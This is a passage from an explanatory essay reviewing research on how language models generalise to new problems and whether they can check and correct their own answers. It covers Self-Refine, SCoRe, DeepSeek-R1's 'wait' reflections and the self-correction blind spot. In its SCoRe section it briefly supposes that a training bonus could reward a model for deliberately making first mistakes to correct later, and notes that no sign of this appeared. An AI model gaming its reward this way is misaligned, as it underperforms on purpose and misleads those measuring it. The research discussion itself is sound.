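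Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, also trained models from scratch, but on a much greater variety of problems, and got a very different result on new material. The models had to find the shortest route between two points on a grid with some streets blocked. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, a closely related paper, compares this to someone who learns to walk the shortest routes in New York and can then do the same with a map of Paris.

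The model was a transformer with eight layers and eight attention heads. The researchers first trained it on 10 million random walks, about 1.3 billion tokens, across all the maps. This taught it which points were connected but not how to find short routes. After this stage, all its routes were possible but none was the shortest. They then trained it on shortest routes of up to 20 moves on one map of 2,000 points, and tested it on three other maps that shared no points with the first. The model had to write each route as a list of compass directions, without any working first.

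The model found a shortest route on the new maps more than 90% of the time. Even a model trained on a fifth of the available data averaged 94%. No route from the training map could be reused, so the model had to apply a method learned on one map to another. It seems to have tracked its distance from the destination. A probe trained on the model's activity on the first map could identify which of ten ranges the remaining distance fell into on a new map, with up to 86% accuracy.

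The model did much better when its training data was more varied. When the training routes started and ended at only 4% of the points on the map, it solved between 8% and 29% of problems on new maps, even when those points were paired in many different ways. When the routes used 32% of the points, it solved up to 91%. With a small amount of training data, the model scored 94% when every example was a different problem, and 82% when there were fewer problems with 32 solutions each. This supports the suspicion that DataAlchemy's models failed on new pairs partly because they were trained on so few.

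Longer routes were much harder. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into halves short enough to fall within the training range and asked the model for each half separately.

| | Routes of 21–30 moves | Routes of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, among cases with both halves correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

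The success rate on whole routes can be broken down as follows:

P(whole) = P(whole | both halves) × P(both halves) + P(whole, but not both halves)

For the longest routes, this gives 0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 ≈ 0.530. The model failed on 41% of the longest routes even when it could solve both halves. It would have nearly always succeeded on these if long routes failed only because they contained more difficult stretches. Accumulated difficulty therefore explains only a small part of the drop. The researchers attribute most of it to what they call recursive instability, the model's inability to keep applying its method reliably over a longer route. Accepting any route that reached the destination, however long, raised the scores but did not remove the decline.

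The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because a question about half a route gives the midpoint, and finding a good midpoint is part of what makes a long route difficult. If the experiment had let the model write out its working, it could have chosen a midpoint first and then solved two short problems.

Adding routes of 32 or 34 moves to the training data raised success on 30-move routes to nearly 90%, though the added routes made up only about 1% of the data. Adding routes of 22 or 24 moves did little, even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 moves made the model worse. But once the training data contains longer routes than the test does, the model no longer has to go beyond the lengths it was trained on. These results are what we'd expect if the model interpolates between lengths, even though it transfers its method between maps.

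Tong and colleagues next tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model with 1 for a shortest route and 0 for anything else. Ordinary training on example routes improved the model at first, then made it worse on long routes as it overfitted. Reinforcement learning kept performance steady for up to 20 passes through the data, but never exceeded the best result from ordinary training, either on new maps or on longer routes. Having the model write ten routes and keeping the shortest raised scores at all lengths, but scores still fell as routes grew longer.

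The shortest-route task may understate what reinforcement learning can do. Reinforcement learning helps most when good answers are hard to produce but easy to check, and finding a shortest route on a grid is nearly as easy as checking one. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that reinforcement learning may work better than imitation when the training examples are noisy.

### Harder problems, new combinations and new strategies

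*OMEGA* applies a similar design to mathematics, using pretrained models. Sun, Hu and colleagues wrote 40 templates that generate problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and combinatorics, along with their answers. The templates let the researchers control what a model practises in its final round of training, but not what it saw in pretraining.

The tests separate three kinds of generalisation, including harder instances and new combinations. A harder instance applies the same method to a bigger problem, such as counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a 12-sided figure after practising on an 8-sided one. A new combination joins skills the model practised separately. For example, a model that has practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

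Some test problems need a different strategy from the one practised in training. One training problem is to count the different five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The usual method is to count separately the words with three, two and one c, which gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Counting case by case is now impractical, but it is easy to count all the words and subtract the impossible ones. Three letters form 3ⁿ words of length n, and only the three words that repeat a single letter throughout need more copies than are available, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

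The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 problems for each setting. According to Dziri (2025), in a post also titled *OMEGA*, accuracy rose by an average of 38 percentage points on familiar problem types and 19 points on harder instances. But training on difficulty levels 1 to 4 hardly helped on level 5. Models that had mastered two skills separately made little progress on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy typically stayed near zero.

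Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique, so it was almost certainly in Qwen's pretraining data. The small model therefore failed to switch from the method it was rewarded for to one it had probably seen in pretraining, rather than failing to invent a method.

OMEGA also tested four stronger models of the time without further training: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7, o3-mini and o4-mini. Their accuracy fell steeply as problems became more complex, in some cases from 80% to almost zero with two or three additional steps. If errors were independent and all steps equally hard, a model that solved 80% of five-step problems would still solve about 70% of eight-step ones. But an extra "step" in OMEGA can require far more calculation, and Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes failed because they avoided tedious work, not because they got the arithmetic wrong.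 In about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses, the model had found the right answer and then abandoned it.

### Different versions of the same easy question

A model that has learned a general method should do about equally well on versions of a problem that differ only in unimportant details. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) tested this with the "Alice in Wonderland" problem. Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too.

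Most models did much better on some versions of a problem than on others, although the versions had the same structure and difficulty. Many ordinary language models scored close to zero despite doing well on standard benchmarks, and they gave confident explanations for their wrong answers. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, did clearly better, but their scores also varied widely between versions. Control problems with a similar form ruled out simple causes, such as trouble reading the numbers.

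The differences in score between versions are more informative than the low scores. A model that follows the right method but sometimes slips should make about as many mistakes on one version as on another, so large differences mean that the result depends on details that shouldn't matter. But some of these models often got certain versions right, which means they had some grasp of the method. The problem has been public since 2024, so a newer model could score highly because it was trained on this question. New, equally simple puzzles would be a better test.

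Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Generalize in the Molecular Domain?*, found a similar sensitivity in language models for chemistry. They made small changes to molecules from the training data while keeping the written structures valid. A single change could lower performance substantially. Tuning the models to use similar molecules as examples helped only partly.

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that a model's score can depend on which character separates the examples in a prompt. On a test of common sense, the score of Llama-3.1-70B varied by 40%, compared with 29% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by 46%. Adding more examples did not remove the problem. A low score under one format is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the rule, as with the spacing of digits in the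 grid puzzles.

### Whether the results apply to the largest models

One objection is that results from a transformer with under a million weights, trained on strings of letters, are weak evidence about a system trained on much of the world's text. Zhao and colleagues assert that their principles extend to large pretrained models, and the first version of their paper reports similar results for several model sizes in one of the experiments. *Note 1*, an online summary of the paper, gives a range of 62,000 to 14 billion weights and mentions tests on LLaMA3 and Qwen3. If the summary is right, size alone doesn't solve the problem. But the objection is as much about the variety of the training data as about size, and a bigger model trained on the same three pairs of operations still learns from only those three.

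Successes in small transformers carry over to larger models more easily than failures do. If a small transformer can learn a method on one map and use it on another, nothing about transformers or next-token prediction makes this impossible. When a small transformer fails, the cause may be its size, its data or a lack of space to write out intermediate steps, and a larger system may have none of these limits.

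Some evidence suggests that the lesson about variety applies to larger models. Tong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on word problems, with about 1,000 examples for each of two topics. On problems about gains and losses, its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the examples covered as many different sets of operations as possible, to 74% when they covered fewer sets with more problems for each, and to 72% when each problem came with ten solutions. On physics problems, it rose from 68% to 77%, 74% and 70% respectively. These differences are modest and come from a single dataset, but they agree with the results on maps.

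The exact limits found in these experiments have mostly not held for newer systems. GPT-4 mostly failed on letter-string problems with a shuffled alphabet, but GPT-5.4 solves nearly all of them. OMEGA's near-zero scores on new strategies came from models with 7 billion weights, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These experiments therefore don't prove that language models can't combine skills or change strategy.

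In large models, too, success probably depends on which kinds of variation the training data contained. The shortest-path model was trained on many points but a narrow range of lengths, and it generalised much better to new points than to new lengths. Outsiders rarely know which kinds of variation a large model's training data contained, so a failure may reflect a gap in the data, and a success may mean only that the data covered that kind of variation.

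Training a large model only on text from before a certain year would combine some advantages of both designs, because the data would be as rich as ordinary language but would not include later inventions. A model trained only on text from before 1930, for instance, could not have read a computer program, so researchers could test whether it learns to write one from a few examples in the prompt. They would have to exclude misdated texts and modern introductions to old books. They would also have to choose the programs carefully, since a program that adds two numbers is little more than arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation. A program with a loop or a function that calls itself would be a much better test of whether the model had learned something its training text did not contain.

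## Asking a model to check its own answer

GPT-3.5 once had to work out what a party host would spend on gift bags at $2 each. She had invited 16 friends and needed 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them wouldn't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter twice and answered $18. After a follow-up prompt to review its answer and find problems with it, GPT-3.5 corrected the answer to $24.

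*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives this example alongside many less flattering ones. The paper uses "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where a model revises an answer with no outside information on whether it was wrong. If this works, it seems to count against the parrot view. A system that only reproduces likely text has already given a likely answer, and a request to check it adds no facts, so checking should not fix wrong answers more often than it spoils right ones.

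### Why a changed answer proves little

GPT-3.5 gave a wrong explanation of its mistake in the gift-bag problem. Its explanation attributed the mistake to the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which was given in the question. The model may therefore not have found the error, and may have just solved the problem again and happened to get it right.

The model may also have imitated the apologies in its training data, or been influenced by the wording of the prompt, since "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues gave the same instruction after GPT-3.5 had correctly calculated that a man would spend $75 on yogurt. It again replied that it had made a mistake, and this time it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

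*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking only "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, suggest that models learn this habit partly from human ratings, because raters may prefer a model that apologises and offers an alternative to one that insists it is right.

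*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of telling a model its answer is wrong from the effect of hinting at the right answer. The models answered short factual questions, and only the user's next message varied. Repeating the question corrected almost no wrong answers. An empty challenge ("I think that's wrong") turned right answers into wrong ones without correcting many wrong ones. Stating an answer in the message did change the models' answers, whether the stated answer was correct or a plausible mistake. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that persisted after the question was repeated once. Further repeats corrected two of them and asking in a new chat corrected none, but stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

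A user who asks "are you sure it isn't Canberra?" and gets a correction has learned very little about the model's ability to check its answer, because the question suggests the correction. Factual recall is also a hard case for self-checking, because a model that misremembers a date can't find the error by rereading the question. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that models sometimes correct themselves partway through a single response, without a hint from the user.

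### Counting the answers that get worse

In the usual experiment, researchers record a model's first answer, ask the same model to review and revise it, and record the final answer. The change in accuracy is the share of answers the model corrects minus the share it changes from right to wrong.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check their own answers to several kinds of problem, including satisfiability (a logic puzzle described below), BBEH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions). All percentages here are shares of the whole test.

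| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice BBEH | 35.0% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, multiple-choice Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |

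Mistral Large solved 81 of the 234 satisfiability problems at first. After checking its answers, it corrected 76 wrong ones and changed five right ones to wrong, for a total of 152 solved. Claude Haiku corrected 51 of its 400 BBEH answers but changed 53 from right to wrong. It lost 38% of its right answers on BBEH and none on satisfiability, so its ability to recognise a right answer depends heavily on the task.

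DeepSeek's gain is less impressive than it looks because the model didn't recognise its right answers very well. It changed 17 of its 27 right answers (63%) to wrong ones. Its score still rose because its other 173 answers were wrong, and it corrected more than 17 of them.

Strong models, by contrast, can lose accuracy when they review their own answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open models, including Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which first solved 1,220 of the 1,319 school word problems in GSM8K. On review, it corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of its right ones, a net loss of four, even though it was about ten times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Falling accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a strong model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and judging this requires both the correction rate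 and the spoiling rate. About half of the model's first attempts also ran into a length limit, so this isn't a clean test of its reasoning.

Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Zhang also tried five revision prompts on 11 models, starting from the same BoolQ answers each time. Average accuracy fell with all five prompts, but it fell least with a neutral one. Most of the prompts that pushed the models to change their answers led them to replace more correct answers with wrong ones.

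### How the early gains came apart

Much of the early optimism came from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the answer using that feedback, for up to four rounds. In one example, the model wrote a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to n, noted in its feedback that the loop was slow, and replaced it with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

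When models checked and revised their own answers, scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. Most of these tasks involved improving quality, such as making a reply more engaging or a program more readable. On school mathematics, the three main models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its mathematical answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points.

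Other researchers had reported much larger gains on reasoning, but Huang and colleagues found that these gains depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop. The software checked each answer and stopped asking for revisions once the model got it right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the tests with and without this check, allowing up to two rounds of revision. The tests included CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

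| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with true labels | Revised twice, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When labels are used to identify a model's wrong answers, random guessing could explain most of the improvement. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who knows an answer is wrong and gets two more guesses among the other four will be right half the time by chance. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the labels.

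Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly without labels because the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them. They tried several wordings of the request on two other models. After one round of self-correction on GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62% to 43.5% with one wording and to 58% with another, and no wording raised accuracy for either model.

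Huang and colleagues also found a simpler flaw in one of the Self-Refine tasks, which asked for text using 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all of them, but the feedback stage checked for missing words. With that prompt, Self-Refine raised coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first draft reached 81.8%, and Self-Refine's correction stage then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

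Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed self-correction research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and turned earlier criticisms into rules for a fair test. The model must not receive the true labels, and its first answer must be the best it can give with the instructions and information used for the correction. They found no earlier study that showed successful self-correction using only feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually suited to checking, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one at a time. Self-correction improved with reliable external feedback, such as from running a program or a proof checker, and with large-scale training in self-correction.

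### Newer benchmarks and a doubtful paradox

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, were more positive. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, compares 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. One method, Self-Refine, raised average scores across several models from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K. Another method, Reflexion, lowered the GSM8K score by 18.8 points when used without outside tools.

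These gains may have little to do with checking. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the GSM8K score to 92.0%, slightly more than Self-Refine did. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. If CorrectBench used them in that form, the starting GPQA score of 18.6% suggests that something besides poor reasoning lowered the score, perhaps the format of the models' answers.

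Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K raises a similar suspicion. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after revision, but Tie and colleagues had measured the same model at about 82% without revision. Zhang's set-up probably lowered the first score, and the second pass recovered part of what the model could already do.

Tie and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet separate sets of right and wrong answers from different models, so this part isn't strictly self-correction. Claude used a method called Chain-of-Verification, which replaces open-ended criticism with specific questions that test the answer. It corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers overall and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones, which sounds excellent. On AQUA, a mathematics test, the figures were 36% and 8%. But Claude's own first answers on AQUA were right 81% of the time, and at those rates it would gain only

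0.19 × 0.36 − 0.81 × 0.08 ≈ 0.004

or less than half a percentage point. On GPQA, where it started at 32%, its rates there would give a gain of about 19 points. That may be much of the reason why Tie and colleagues saw little improvement in DeepSeek-V3, which had high scores to begin with. They suggest that it already checks its work before answering.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, concluded that more accurate models are worse at correcting their own mistakes. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat answered 94% correctly and corrected 16.7% of its mistakes. GPT-3.5 answered 66% correctly and corrected 26.8% of its mistakes, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 70% correctly and corrected 29.1%. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. GPT-3.5 classed 62% of its own errors as calculation slips,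 while DeepSeek classed only 22% that way and attributed most of the rest to misreading the problem or faulty logic.

The evidence for a paradox is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 mistakes and corrected five, so its true correction rate could plausibly be between 6% and 35%, a range that includes the rates of both other models. The comparison also uses different problems for each model. A model that solves 94% of a test has only the problems it finds hardest left to correct, so we'd expect it to correct a smaller share of them even if it were the best checker of the three.

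When Li showed Claude its 148 wrong solutions and asked whether they were correct, Claude rejected only 15. When asked to verify and fix them, it got the right answer to 43. It therefore corrected at least 28 solutions that it hadn't rejected in the first test, which suggests that it often just solved the problem again. GPT-3.5 rejected 81.5% of its wrong solutions, but Li didn't test it on right ones, and a model that rejected every solution would have scored 100%.

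### Why checking can be easier than solving

Satisfiability is the clearest example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check. It asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every clause in a formula true. Take three variables and three clauses:

(A or B), (not A or C), (not B or not C)

Suppose a model proposes that all three variables are true. The first clause holds because A is true, and the second because C is true. The third fails because it requires B or C to be false. Setting B to false fixes it, and the first clause still holds because A is true. Each step of the check involves only a couple of variables.

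Checking a proposed solution takes a single pass through the clauses. Finding one can be much harder, because n variables allow 2ⁿ combinations. Three variables give eight, and thirty give more than a billion. Some methods avoid trying them all, but none is known to be fast on every formula.

If a model has any general ability to follow such a check, it should revise better when checking is easy. Stav and colleagues looked for this pattern in 23 types of BBEH task. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rated each type from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain from self-correction had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning needed. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Movie recommendation was rated low on both measures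 and lost 4.3 points after self-correction, while a set of logic puzzles gained 16.2.

I think this pattern is real but loose, with many exceptions. Those logic puzzles scored only 36 for verifiability, and the most verifiable task, matching brackets, gained just 3.1 points. The correlation with verifiability was statistically significant for three of the five models, and the correlation with reasoning for two. The scores are also the opinions of two language models, although they mostly agreed.

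A model may fail to check an answer correctly even when the check is simple. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Checking a colouring only requires going through the links one by one. GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 networks correctly at the first attempt, but only one after criticising and revising its own colourings for up to 15 rounds. It had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the networks but didn't recognise any of them, usually because it claimed that two points were linked when they weren't. When the researchers showed it 100 correct colourings, it accepted two.

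Newer models do much better on satisfiability, a different problem that is just as mechanical to check. They can also sometimes check answers they can't produce. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a biology task on reading genetic sequences, models almost never generated a valid answer, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and each model's judgements agreed with human experts more often than its steps were correct. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

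Checking still depends on some of the same skills as solving. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models that couldn't work out an electrical circuit also made systematic errors when checking answers about it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that reasoning models get worse at spotting errors as problems get harder. *The Future of Facts* (2026) even cites work in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them.

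### Checking or just trying again

Three rounds of Self-Refine call the model seven times. To test whether checking helps, we need to compare it with using the same computation to generate independent answers and taking the most common one. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other's answers. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for taking the most common answer.

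*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-correction with voting more carefully, counting every token that each method generated. It tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests. On the harder test, the largest model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine and 73.0% with a vote that used the same number of tokens. Across 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat voting.

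Mirzaei also compared two ways of choosing an answer from the same attempts. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the final answer was either the one it picked as best or the most common one. On the harder test, the 3-billion-weight model scored 52.0% with its own picks and 69.3% with the most common answer. For the largest model, the scores were 71.3% and 72.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smallest model picked the first solution on its list about three-quarters of the time. Under the published version of Reflexion, it also judged all its answers correct, so it never tried again.

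These models are small by current standards, and the gap was closing as they grew. A good checker could also find right answers that voting would miss, such as when a model gives the same wrong answer in six attempts out of eight and the right answer in the other two. We expect checking to overtake voting first on problems where right answers are rare but easy to recognise.

Stav and colleagues ran no such control, so Mistral Large may have improved on the satisfiability problems simply because its second attempt was better. The first prompt asked for a solution, while the second also told the model to go through the clauses one by one, which probably produced more careful work. Luck alone can't explain the improvement, because a second attempt of the same quality as the first would have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, and the model would have stayed near 35%.

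If Mistral had solved each problem again without using its first answer, with a 65% chance of success, it would have changed about 28 of its 81 right answers to wrong ones. It changed five. Part of that difference must be because the problems it got right the first time were easier, but we would expect such a low figure if the model was recognising correct solutions and keeping them.

A vote would be a poor control for satisfiability, because a formula can have several correct solutions, and the small formula above has two. A better control would give the model the same clause-by-clause instructions and the same number of tokens, but hide its first answer. Any advantage from seeing the first answer would then have to come from checking it.

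### What a correct check requires of a model

Selective correction is consistent with the idea that a model produces likely text. Once a model has written that B and C are both true and that the third clause therefore fails, "the solution is correct" is no longer a likely continuation, so a text predictor can correct itself if it gets that intermediate step right. The original argument was too strong because it assumed that a request to check gives the model nothing new. The request lets the model write out a check and then use what it has written.

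The generalisation happens in the intermediate step, when the model judges each clause of a new formula by looking up the values of the variables and applying "or" and "not" to them. Similar examples are little help, because changing a single value can turn a correct solution into a wrong one. A model that judges clauses reliably in formulas it has never seen is applying a rule, much as models do when they continue patterns of random words. But the rule is familiar, since it appears in any introduction to logic, and Stav and colleagues spelled it out in their revision prompt.

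Stechly and colleagues argued that if models only retrieve approximate matches from their training data, whether a problem is easy to check shouldn't make a difference. By that argument, the correlation between ease of checking and gains from self-correction is evidence against mere retrieval. The evidence is weaker because tasks that are easy to check are also likely to have the most worked checks in the training data. Researchers could test whether this familiarity matters by comparing a new puzzle that has an unfamiliar rule with one that is equally easy to check but has a common rule. If a model corrected its mistakes equally well on both, familiarity with the checks couldn't explain its success.

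## Corrections that reasoning models make unprompted

Reasoning models often write a word like "wait" partway through their working and go back over a step without being asked. They learn this habit in training. When prompted to review their answers, models often replaced right ones with wrong ones, but most of those models had not been trained to correct themselves. Such training might teach a model to find its own mistakes, or only to write as if it were looking for them.

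### Rewarding a better second answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell by 11 percentage points when it was asked to check its answers. They first trained the model to imitate examples in which its wrong answers were followed by right ones, but this hardly helped. The model got better at correcting the mistakes in the collected examples but worse at correcting new ones it made itself, and it mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged.

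Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second answer also produced a model that rarely changed its mind. A model can earn the full reward by correcting a poor first answer, or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, and both strategies work equally well on the training problems. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive in two stages:

1. The software rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model therefore has to earn its reward by improving on a first answer that it can't change much.
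2. The software then rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for spoiling a right one, and 0 otherwise. If α is above 1, the total reward is higher for a corrected mistake (1 + α) than for two right answers (2), so the bonus could in principle encourage deliberate mistakes. There was no sign of this, since 60% of first answers were right with or without the bonus.

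| Training | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| Imitating paired corrections | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did this to 30% of its right answers before training and about 2% afterwards, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. The gain from the second answer fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

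Unlike the prompted methods, SCoRe also used computation better than voting alone. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4%, while writing 16, correcting each one and then voting raised it by 10.5%. SCoRe shows that correction can be trained, but it doesn't show that models correct themselves unprompted, because the second answer still followed a prompt that warned of a possible error.

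### How "wait" entered the working

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that began to re-examine its work without being asked. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was a forerunner of the released DeepSeek-R1. It was trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response kept to a required format, not on whether the model checked its work.

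For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the software compared each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and count only the reward for correctness. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, including any checks they contain. If attempts with checks are right more often, checking becomes more common, even though checking itself earns no reward.

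During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's use of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and responses became noticeably longer at that point, which may partly explain why the model wrote "wait" more often.

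The best-known example comes from the model's attempt to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. Partway through, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again by repeating its first step. But the algebra in the published extract is correct up to that point, and the extract stops before the answer, so it shows the model re-examining its work but not correcting a mistake.

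### Errors that models miss in their own output

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't recognise the mistake, or because nothing prompts it to look for one. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by showing models the same error in two places. In a trivial example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the error "The answer is 3" is already in either the model's own reply or the user's message. The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but ended its reply without comment when the error was its own.

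Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own output has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5% on tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Some commercial models had the same weakness, including Claude Sonnet 4, at 41.4%.

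Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 91%. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors.

Part of the blind spot may arise because the models stop writing. Once a reply contains an answer, the likeliest continuation is often to end it, whereas a user's message always calls for a response. Adding "Wait" to the reply makes it unnatural to stop there. But it also seems to matter whether the error is in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Tsui measured the average difference in internal activity between these two cases in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Subtracting this difference while a model processed its own error generally made it correct more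 errors, while a random change of the same size mostly didn't. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

Ordinary training data could easily produce such a blind spot, because people usually publish their finished answers without their discarded attempts. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "hold on", in several collections used to train models after pretraining. The median example contained none in five ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections written largely by reasoning models. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 examples from one of these two, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

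These percentages describe planted errors, many of which were easy to spot. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how many they could have corrected, but it suggests that most of the mistakes a model leaves in its work are hard for it to detect, whoever appears to have made them. Every test item contained an error, so the experiment doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

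### Second thoughts after the first answer

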